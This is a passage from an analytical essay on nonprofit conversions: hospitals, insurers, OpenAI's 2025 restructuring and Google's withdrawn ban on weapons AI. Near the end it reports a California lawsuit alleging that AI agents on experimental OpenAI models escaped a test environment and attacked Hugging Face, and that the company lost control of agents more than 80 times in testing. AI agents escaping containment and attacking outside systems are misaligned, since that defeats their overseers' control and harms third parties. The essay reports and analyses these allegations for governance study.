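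About half the states have since passed laws specifically on health-care conversions. In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) compared these laws and found that hospitals were less likely to convert where the attorney general or another agency could veto the deal. Rules that required only advance notice, a non-binding opinion, public hearings or later monitoring had no detectable effect on the number of conversions. Of Rost's three conditions for accountability, only the power to impose consequences seems to have mattered. Monitoring might still improve how a hospital behaves after it converts, but this comparison did not test that.

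The foundation gets the money but usually no say in how the new owner runs the hospital. Cutler and Horwitz noticed that directors paid surprisingly little attention to this. Many said the buyer had promised to keep essential services such as the emergency room open, but the promises were unwritten or too vague to enforce. States can attach binding conditions to a sale, and *Considerations for state-imposed conditions on healthcare provider transactions* recommends that officials tie them to concrete goals. Without such conditions, the law protects the value of the charity's assets much better than it protects the work they supported.

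### Trouble before the sale

According to Herpfer and colleagues, most hospitals that give up nonprofit status do so after years of weak finances have used up their reserves, often as the last alternative to closing. Cutler and Horwitz followed one Denver hospital system through three changes of ownership. Its nonprofit board, worried about debt and a new Medicare payment system, sold it in 1985 to a for-profit company, AMI. AMI then took on so much debt in a leveraged buyout that it stopped work on a half-built patient tower. In 1991 doctors and former board members formed a new nonprofit and bought the hospitals back, with a $30 million grant and a $30 million loan from the foundation created by the first sale. By 1995 the nonprofit, now called HealthOne, owed about $350 million, and it entered a joint venture with Columbia/HCA, which HCA had become after a merger.

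Wesley, by contrast, was large and stable. Its former directors recalled seeing the sale as a way to keep the hospital and gain cash, since HCA would keep Wesley open and the foundation could spend the proceeds on public health. Most of the directors were businessmen, and some enjoyed dealing with a powerful corporation. Cutler and Horwitz concluded that the directors' culture and their view of the mission mattered more at Wesley than money.

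Commercial pressure can change an organisation well before its legal form changes. The Abell Foundation's *Blue Cross Conversion*, written while CareFirst was considering a merger with a for-profit company, reports that the insurer had already pulled back from selling policies to individuals and small firms in Maryland. A nonprofit may convert because it has already drifted from its mission, and the conversion may also cause further drift.

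This means a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of conversion. Researchers usually also track similar organisations that stayed nonprofit over the same years, and subtract their change. Suppose the death rate rises from 10% to 12% at a converting hospital and from 10% to 11% at comparable nonprofits. Researchers would then attribute one percentage point of the rise to the conversion, rather than two. But if the converting hospital was already deteriorating faster than the others, even that one point may have occurred without the conversion. A struggling hospital can also recover for reasons unrelated to its new owner, which would make conversion look better than it is.

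### Two studies of patient deaths

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, tracked each hospital from more than five years before its conversion to for-profit status. They used 73,503 hospital admissions between 1984 and 1995 of people on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans. Before any adjustment, 25% of patients admitted more than five years before a conversion died within a year, compared with 39% of those admitted one to two years after it. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, disability and many other factors, the rise was 9 percentage points. Death rates had been flat before the conversion, so the rise did not continue an earlier trend. It had disappeared by the third year after the conversion.

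Picone and colleagues also found a plausible cause for the rise in deaths after hospitals became for-profit. The new owners cut staff, and the wage bill fell much faster than the headcount, which suggests that skilled employees left first. Employment was lowest one to two years after conversion, when deaths were highest, and then partly recovered. Picone and colleagues suggest that managers cut too many staff, saw the results and reversed some of the cuts. Hospitals that went from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership had no such rise in deaths, so the disruption of changing owners is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

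Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha studied later conversions and reported much more reassuring results in *JAMA* in 2014. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that they matched each converting hospital with nonprofits of similar size and teaching status in the same area. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* adds that they compared the two years before conversion with the two years after, leaving out the year of the change.

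| | Picone and colleagues | Joynt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions to for-profit | 133, in 1984–1995 | 237, in 2003–2010 |
| Comparison group | About 3,400 hospitals that kept their status | 631 matched hospitals |
| Deaths | Up 9 points within a year of admission, then back to normal | No difference |
| Profit margin | Up 6 points by the third year | Up 2.2 points, against 0.4 in the comparison group |
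| Staffing | Fell sharply, then partly recovered | No sign of worse nurse staffing |
| Medicare revenue | No change in payment per stay | No evidence of higher payments |

The choice of years does not explain the disagreement over deaths. Joynt and colleagues looked at the same two years after conversion in which the earlier study found an increase. Using a later baseline would not have hidden that increase, because death rates in the earlier sample were, if anything, slightly lower just before conversion.

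Sample size is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. Only 2,592 of the admissions in the earlier study were at hospitals that became for-profit, and the averages that Picone and colleagues report imply that about 200 of those fell one to two years after conversion. The margin of error on their 9-point increase runs from about 2 to 17 percentage points. In their main analysis, the increases at 30 days and six months were small enough to be due to chance, but a second analysis comparing hospitals within the same area found larger and longer-lasting effects. Joynt and colleagues had records for 1.8 million patients at converting hospitals, according to *Hospital for profit conversion no impact on quality of care*, so they were very unlikely to miss an increase of 9 points.

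By the 2000s, the government was publishing quality scores for individual hospitals and consumer groups had begun to campaign on patient safety, so a hospital that let care slip was more likely to be noticed than in the earlier period. The outcomes measured also differ, because Joynt and colleagues relied partly on process measures, which record whether staff followed recommended steps. These improved by 6% at converting hospitals and 5.6% at the others.

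For the typical conversion under public reporting, the later study is better evidence on deaths, but it is weaker on access for poor patients. The share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, did not change at converting hospitals relative to the others, and neither did the share who were Black or Hispanic. However, Joynt and colleagues had no reliable measure of free care for uninsured people and said they could not rule out a fall in it. The for-profit hospitals' trade association still announced that the study had settled the matter "conclusively". It did not mention the study's finding that conversion had not produced the better care that for-profit owners had promised.

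### State laws as a test

Matching can't remove every difference between hospitals that convert and those that don't. Herpfer and colleagues tried to get around this by using state laws on conversions. A law that makes conversion harder should affect which hospitals convert, but there is no obvious reason it would otherwise change how they treat patients. If hospitals in states without such laws convert more often and also cut some service, the conversions are the likely cause. The data covered 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, and 509 of them became for-profit. The laws did not coincide with particular parties taking office or with mergers in general, although hospitals had lobbied over some of the laws.

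Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, which must treat people who can't pay, and to provide fewer days of care to Medicaid patients. They became less likely to offer social workers, and they added intensive-care beds for surgery, which is profitable, while removing other intensive-care beds. Payroll and building costs fell. In a simpler comparison, converted hospitals became less likely to have a doctor on the board and more likely to have someone with a business or law degree.

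The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Emergency room spending is estimated to fall by $55,000 per bed when the likelihood of being for-profit rises by one standard deviation. But the average hospital spent only about $40,000 per bed, and an actual conversion is a bigger change than one standard deviation. Herpfer and colleagues reply that the method measures the effect on hospitals whose decision depended on the law, probably ones in deep financial trouble. They may be right, but the estimate still can't apply to an ordinary hospital.

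The newer study found that overall profit did not rise significantly, because converted hospitals lost donations and grants and had to pay tax. Both older studies reported higher margins after conversion. Some of that increase may be recovery from earlier financial trouble, since the converting hospitals in Joynt's study started with lower margins than their matches. That explanation fits the earlier of the two studies less well, because margins there ended up 6 percentage points higher than before the trouble began.

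Herpfer and colleagues point to the tax code as one reason nonprofits had kept the unprofitable services. To stay tax-exempt, a hospital has to run an emergency room open to everyone and accept patients on public insurance. Some of what looked like devotion to a mission was therefore a condition of a subsidy, and hospitals cut back when the condition no longer applied. This explanation is probably more useful than sincere purpose to anyone designing a commitment, because it suggests paying for good behaviour and stopping the payment when the behaviour stops.

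### Insurers with and without market power

States had excused Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans from taxes and some insurance rules, and expected them in return to cover people whom other insurers turned away. Critics of conversion feared higher premiums and more people without insurance. In North Carolina, the state's consultants calculated that the local plan would need $562 million in extra premiums over five years to reach its profit target, and that nearly 14,000 more people would be uninsured. INDY Week's *Blue Cross change course* reports that the plan dropped its proposal on the day regulators released these figures. The plan denied any connection and called the figures hypothetical.

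Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied conversions in 11 states and 28 local markets. An earlier version, which Dafny wrote with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan and released in 2012, found no significant effect on premiums on average. The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers* quotes figures from that version. Premiums for employers' policies rose by roughly 13%, or $1,300 on a policy that had cost $10,000, where the converting plan had held more than about 20% of the market, and barely changed where it had held less. Prices had followed similar paths beforehand in markets where plans tried to convert and failed, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the increase.

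A small insurer that raises its prices loses customers to rivals, so it charges about the same whether or not it has shareholders. A dominant insurer can raise prices and keep most of its customers. As a nonprofit, it had apparently chosen not to, perhaps because it cared more about how many people it covered. In the keep-or-drop rule, the forgone profit was close to zero for the small insurer and large for the dominant one, and only the dominant insurer had any restraint to abandon. After it raised its premiums, its rivals raised theirs by similar amounts. Better service is unlikely to explain the increase, because every rival would have had to improve by the same amount at the same time.

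The forecast that conversions would leave more people uninsured looks wrong. Lieber estimates that five years after a conversion, the share of people with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about a million more insured people across the 16 states. States that blocked a conversion saw no such increase. The gain is uncertain because Dafny's earlier version found no significant effect on the uninsured, although Lieber allowed more time for one to appear.

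However, the newly insured were healthy people without disabilities, and the gains came entirely from states that let insurers charge sick people more. PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, a post by an organisation that campaigns for public insurance, reprints Dafny's conclusion that rival insurers' medical spending rose after a conversion, which suggests that the converted plans had avoided or discouraged sicker customers. As at Compartamos, the plans may have served more people after converting. But they had received tax exemptions for covering people other insurers didn't want, and they seem to have become worse at doing that.

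### Quality that outsiders can't see

Margins or premiums usually rose after conversion, and payrolls often fell. Death rates and official quality scores mostly did not worsen, at least after the 1990s. Joynt's summary, quoted in the Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016), was that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality".

Picone and colleagues theorized that because Medicare pays a hospital a fixed price for each admission, an owner who wants profit would cut whatever patients and their doctors can't observe, and might even spend more on pleasant rooms and good food. People notice a death on the ward but rarely trace a death eight months later to a skipped test or a badly planned discharge. The theory fits their finding that the clearest increase was in deaths within a year. It also fits the cuts that Herpfer and colleagues found in emergency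 care and social work, which do not show up in an average death rate. They found no change in local mortality after conversions, but patients rated converted hospitals lower and were less willing to recommend them.

Quality scores can also rise without care improving. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* examined agencies that send nurses and carers to people's homes. Three years after an agency changed hands, its official rating had risen by almost half a star. The improvements were in measures that the agencies reported themselves, while hospital stays and emergency visits, which are measured from insurance claims, did not change. Only 60 of the 429 sales turned a nonprofit or government agency into a for-profit one, so the study is weak evidence about conversion but a good reason to distrust self-reported measures. An AI company that designs and runs its own safety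 tests is in much the same position as these agencies.

Staff may notice problems that the scores don't capture. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. The comparison covers only one point in time, and the hospitals may have differed for reasons other than ownership.

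Private equity funds buy companies to resell them at a profit. Most research on their purchases concerns nursing homes that were already for-profit, so it measures the effect of an owner wanting profit more urgently rather than the effect of giving up nonprofit status. Herpfer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gupta and colleagues that found worse patient health and weaker compliance with care standards after these buyouts. Private equity also paid for a fifth of the hospital conversions in Herpfer and colleagues' sample, so some of the apparent effect of for-profit status may come from private equity ownership.

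Wesley's history also suggests that the particular owner matters. The hospital lost money under HCA between 1986 and 1990. Its profit margin reached 10 to 15% only after HCA merged with Columbia in 1993, eight years after the hospital gave up nonprofit status. Medicare patients' average stay fell from 8.1 days to 6.6 between 1992 and 1995. Cutler and Horwitz suspect that the hospital was also moving patients to its own rehabilitation centre partway through treatment, so that Medicare paid twice.

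The Catholic hospitals across town, which were still nonprofit, soon did much the same. They merged, shortened stays and opened rehabilitation units, and their margin rose from 1–2% to 7%. Wichita had 49 rehabilitation beds in 1985 and 160 ten years later. A study that used the Catholic hospitals as the comparison group would have found little effect from Wesley's conversion, because they had changed too. This problem is worse for AI, where the few frontier companies watch each other closely, so none is a clean comparison for the rest.

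## OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation

OpenAI converted from a charity to a for-profit business in stages, whereas most hospitals that made this change did so in a single sale. It began as a charity in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of the business and formally controls it. An earlier plan would have removed that control.

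OpenAI says it aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Before each change to its legal structure, it raised its estimate of what this would cost.

| Date | Legal form | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Delaware nonprofit | Donations, eventually about $137 million in cash |
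| March 2019 | Subsidiary with capped profits, run by the nonprofit | OpenAI estimated that AGI would take about $10 billion; Microsoft invested $1 billion that July |
| November 2023 | No change, but the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back | Microsoft had committed about $13 billion |
| December 2024 | Plan for a company free of nonprofit control | A $6.6 billion funding round in October, and a $500 billion data-centre venture announced in January |
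| May 2025 | Revised plan that kept nonprofit control but ended the profit caps | A $40 billion round, partly conditional on restructuring |
| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation controlled by the foundation | A valuation of about $500 billion |

The nonprofit's board managed the 2019 subsidiary directly, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023, pressure from employees helped to bring Altman back after the board fired him. Those employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. No legal document changed, but the episode showed that the board's strongest power, firing the chief executive, was of little use if the staff refused to work under its decision.

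### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 OpenAI said its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that later investors would have lower caps. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, whereas without a cap the investor would keep all of it.

In 2019, OpenAI's promise to cap investors' returns at a hundred times their original investment cost them little, because few start-ups ever return that much. The cap became expensive only as OpenAI succeeded and investors stood to give up more profit.

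The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps and received a larger ordinary stake in return. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original plan, cites a 2023 report that the nonprofit held about 2% of the subsidiary. The nonprofit now owns 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025.

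The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if it is extremely successful, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. Suppose the caps would have limited all the other owners to a combined $500 billion. If the company eventually pays out $400 billion, nobody reaches a cap, so the nonprofit would get 2%, or $8 billion, under the old arrangement and $104 billion under the new one. If the company pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get everything above $500 billion, or $1.5 trillion, under the old arrangement and $520 billion under the new one. The two are equal at a payout of about $676 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed its actual caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the real break-even point.

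The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant could recover part of the loss, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a financial reason to prefer speed when its job may be to insist on caution.

### Whether investors needed the nonprofit out of the way

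On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Becoming a public benefit corporation would let OpenAI "raise the necessary capital with conventional terms", according to the announcement quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

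OpenAI needed money because donations had never come close to what it now wanted to spend. The Markup (2025) reports that OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture, less than a month after its restructuring plan. Investors also attached conditions. SoftBank, which led the $40 billion funding round of March 2025, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

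Critics thought the nonprofit was giving up far too much. OpenAI had pledged in its founding documents that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose (KPBS, 2025), yet press reports in January 2025 valued the stake the nonprofit would get at about $30 billion. That was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two recent valuations was used, and it came with no control. Meta, a competitor, asked California to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would otherwise enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they began to make money. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

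By then OpenAI had retreated, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the business but that it would remove its profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had opened a review in October 2024.

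The nonprofit probably kept control mainly because Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court to block the deal, but OpenAI's managers also had their own reason to want a controlling nonprofit. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk. If the nonprofit's board is friendly to the current managers, its sole right to appoint directors protects them as well as the mission.

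OpenAI's later fundraising is the best evidence on its argument for restructuring. In March 2026, while the foundation still appointed the directors, the company's funding round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Nonprofit control of that kind was therefore not an obstacle to raising enormous sums. The profit caps may have been, because no comparable round closed while the caps were certain to stay. OpenAI's argument thus supports removing the caps much better than it supports the original plan to remove nonprofit control.

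### The mission and the promise to help a rival

OpenAI has changed how it describes its purpose. In its launch announcement in December 2015, it promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its first certificate of incorporation said that it would "seek to open source technology" where applicable. The Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, set the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI could pursue that aim while keeping its technology secret, or even if someone else built AGI.

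OpenAI's tax return for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity" and kept the phrase about financial return, but the return for 2024 contained neither. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the new structure's first year, overstates the change when it says OpenAI removed safety from its mission. A tax return only summarises the mission, while the certificate of incorporation binds the directors. California required the certificate to keep the existing mission, which Jennings's office described in October 2025 as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The loss of the phrase about financial return matters more, because a company whose shareholders' returns are uncapped could hardly still call itself unconstrained by financial return.

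The Charter also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI explained in 2018 that it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said a typical trigger would be a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise, too, required little of OpenAI when the company made it. Keeping it now could mean giving up most of the value of a company that investors price at more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and whether its values are good enough. The December 2024 plan did not mention the promise. The promise survived because the attorneys general asked for the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions".

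It is unclear how far OpenAI's memorandum with California secures the Charter's promise to help a rival that meets certain conditions. The memorandum says the company will publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could object if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, but he would have a much harder time persuading a judge that a particular rival had met the conditions and that OpenAI now had to help it.

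### What the attorneys general secured

The terms are in a statement from Jennings and in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, the day before the restructuring took effect. Both officials agreed not to object to the deal if OpenAI kept to their conditions, but neither approved it.

The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it alone the power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation chooses the replacements. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or,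 with an exception for acquisitions, issue new shares that carry a vote in board elections. The foundation's economic stake is much less dominant. Microsoft holds 27%, slightly more than the foundation, and has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, including lobbying, they may weigh both. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's first chair under the new structure, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve on the board.

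| Promise before 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Dropped | Kept in part: it appoints directors and can stop unsafe releases |
| The mission comes before profit | Directors balance the two | Kept for safety and security only |
| Investors' profits are capped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Not mentioned | Dropped, apart from the safety powers |
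| OpenAI helps a rival that is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Kept as a published principle |

Most of the promises that survived are ones the attorneys general wrote into their conditions. Bonta's legal powers cover charitable assets, and the memorandum required the deal to be fair to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". The deal could meet that test if the foundation received a large enough stake in exchange for giving up the profit caps. No official insisted on keeping the caps or Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI dropped both.

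This is still a much better result than most hospital conversions produced, since it gives the foundation a say as well as money. But it is less than OpenAI had promised, and some of the protections depend on the foundation choosing to use them. Its board may give up the Class N shares. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a weaker mission, but the memorandum gives Bonta no veto. He has somewhat more power than officials under the notice-only hospital laws, because he can hire experts at the foundation's expense, can sue over a breach of the memorandum in a San Francisco court, and keeps his ordinary powers over charities.

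The other weak point is the foundation board's independence from the company. When the deal closed, every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. It did try in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days, which mostly supports Weissman's point. The attorneys general asked for one more foundation-only director within a year, and for annual training on directors' separate duties for those who sit on both boards. Training seems unlikely to do much to keep those duties separate when the same person votes on both boards.

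### Since the recapitalisation

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Bonta's office declined to join him in April 2025, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, but it suggests that even a very wealthy donor cannot rely much on the courts to hold a charity to its purpose.

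A month later, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an IPO. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company was valued at $852 billion and still spending more than it earned. If that valuation included the $122 billion raised in March, and the foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22%, worth around $190 billion. The foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares.

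By OpenAI's account, its annualized revenue grew from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to more than $20 billion two years later, but its costs have also grown quickly. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue. In the autumn OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors, then cut its target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors complained about the price and how much cash the company needed. By December it had secured about $11 billion, and it now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI therefore needs its funders more than it did in 2019, and resource dependence theory would predict that they will ask for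 more in return.

Some campaigners want the attorneys general to reopen the terms before the listing. A coalition that includes Economic Security California, an advocacy group, has asked Bonta for an independent valuation of what the nonprofit is owed. The request is reasonable because outsiders still cannot value the old caps or the new warrant, and a mistake will be harder to correct once the public owns the shares.

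In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent director, OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board but not the company's. He became the second of the foundation's eleven directors to serve only on its board. Two finance executives who had joined in July sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this degree of independence the bare minimum and also lists more ordinary conflicts of interest. Altman, for instance, holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

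In July 2026, less than two months before Christiano's appointment, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI. It was the most serious test of the safety arrangements so far. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

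If the allegations are right, the foundation's best-known safety power, its committee's authority to halt a release, would not have stopped a model that escaped before anyone proposed releasing it. The committee is also responsible for overseeing safety practices during development, so the escape falls within its remit, but the public does not know what the committee did about the earlier warning signs that the complaint describes. Bonta sued both the company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could also use against a company that had never been a charity.

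## Google's ban on AI for weapons and surveillance

The attorneys general could hold OpenAI to some of its promises because a charity had made them, but nobody outside Google had similar power to enforce its promise not to build AI for weapons. That promise was a published principle that Google could delete at any time. Its main defenders were Google's own employees, who had won it in 2018 by protesting against a Pentagon contract. They protested again in 2026, against a much broader contract, but Google still signed it.

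### Project Maven

The 2018 contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones and help the military find targets. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. When the work became public in March 2018, managers played it down to staff, describing it as a $9 million project. Leaked emails then showed that Google's business development team expected it to eventually bring in $250 million a year.

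Nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work (Gizmodo, 2018). In it, they urged the company to swear off "warfare technology" and warned that Maven put its reputation at risk (The Intercept, 2019). About a dozen people resigned, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision.

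On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision, according to a Gizmodo report cited by The Washington Times (2018). Executives rarely admit this, so Maven is unusually good evidence that employee opposition can outweigh expected revenue. But Google gave up less than this suggests. It let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and the $250 million was a sales forecast, not money anyone had offered. The Pentagon also had other potential suppliers, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had competed for the project, according to PBS News Hour.

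### What the 2018 principles allowed

The following week Google published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards" for its research and business decisions. They included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue":

1. technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google might go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
2. weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
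3. technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
4. technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

The ban was much narrower than the policy against military work that the petitioners had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

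The ban's reach also depended on the words "principal purpose". Unlike a missile guidance program, a cloud service or a general-purpose language model has no obvious principal purpose, so an army could arguably use either to help choose targets without Google having built a weapon in the sense of the second clause. This loophole was fairly small in 2018, when most AI systems did one job. It covered nearly everything Google could sell to an army once the company's main AI product was Gemini, a family of models that will attempt almost any task.

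The list affected Google's choices at first. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it probably had little chance of winning anyway.

### Military cloud work while the ban stood

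In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a general-purpose service intended for civil servants can also have military users.

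In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total until 2028. A copy of Google's *AI Principles* from May 2024 still referred to "specific application areas we will not pursue".

By the time Google deleted the ban, its practice had already moved a long way from 2018, when it walked away from both Maven and JEDI. But neither cloud contract clearly broke the principles, which expressly allowed military work, and the public doesn't know enough about how either military used the services to say whether a particular use did. Nimbus is the more troubling of the two. A supplier that promises to keep its AI out of certain uses needs a way to stop a customer who ignores the promise, usually by cutting the customer off. On the reported terms, Google gave up that remedy for an entire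 government four years before it deleted the ban, which is a mild form of decoupling. It could still object to a particular use, but the Israeli body responsible would have had little reason to listen.

### The revision of February 2025

Google published new principles on 4 February 2025, two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What it did with the clause in 2025 |
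|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Kept the weighing of benefits against risks, as a general test |
| Weapons | Deleted it |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted it |
| Technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | Replaced the ban with a promise of oversight and due diligence to "align with" such principles |

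The new wording on human rights also lists "user goals" and "social responsibility" among the things Google will try to align with. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That seems a little harsh, since due diligence can stop a project. But the change made it much harder to check whether Google follows its principles. An outsider who learns that Google has supplied a targeting system can tell that it has broken a ban on weapons, but would need the company's own estimates of benefits and risks to tell whether it had weighed them properly.

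The deletion was also partly a silent revision. Google announced that it had updated its principles, but when reporters asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post that did not mention them, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). If the omission was meant to keep the change quiet, it failed within a day, because the old list was well known and reporters could compare the two versions.

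In the post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the new approach by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In an interview soon afterwards, Hassabis added that the world had become much more dangerous.

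EPIC, an American privacy group, replied in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language and should put preventing harm ahead of profit. The NYU centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive but thought the company should justify the change and explain in detail what safeguards it would use instead.

The argument about democracies gives a reason to help democratic governments defend themselves, which Google could have done by writing an exception for them. It does not explain why Google also deleted its promise about surveillance that violates international norms and weakened the one about international law.

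Hassabis also said in the interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that they had always depended on whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, points out that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Only the first of the four clauses from 2018 contained such a test. Hassabis's own position had also moved further than most. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he said that the sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, and in 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

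### Gemini at the Pentagon

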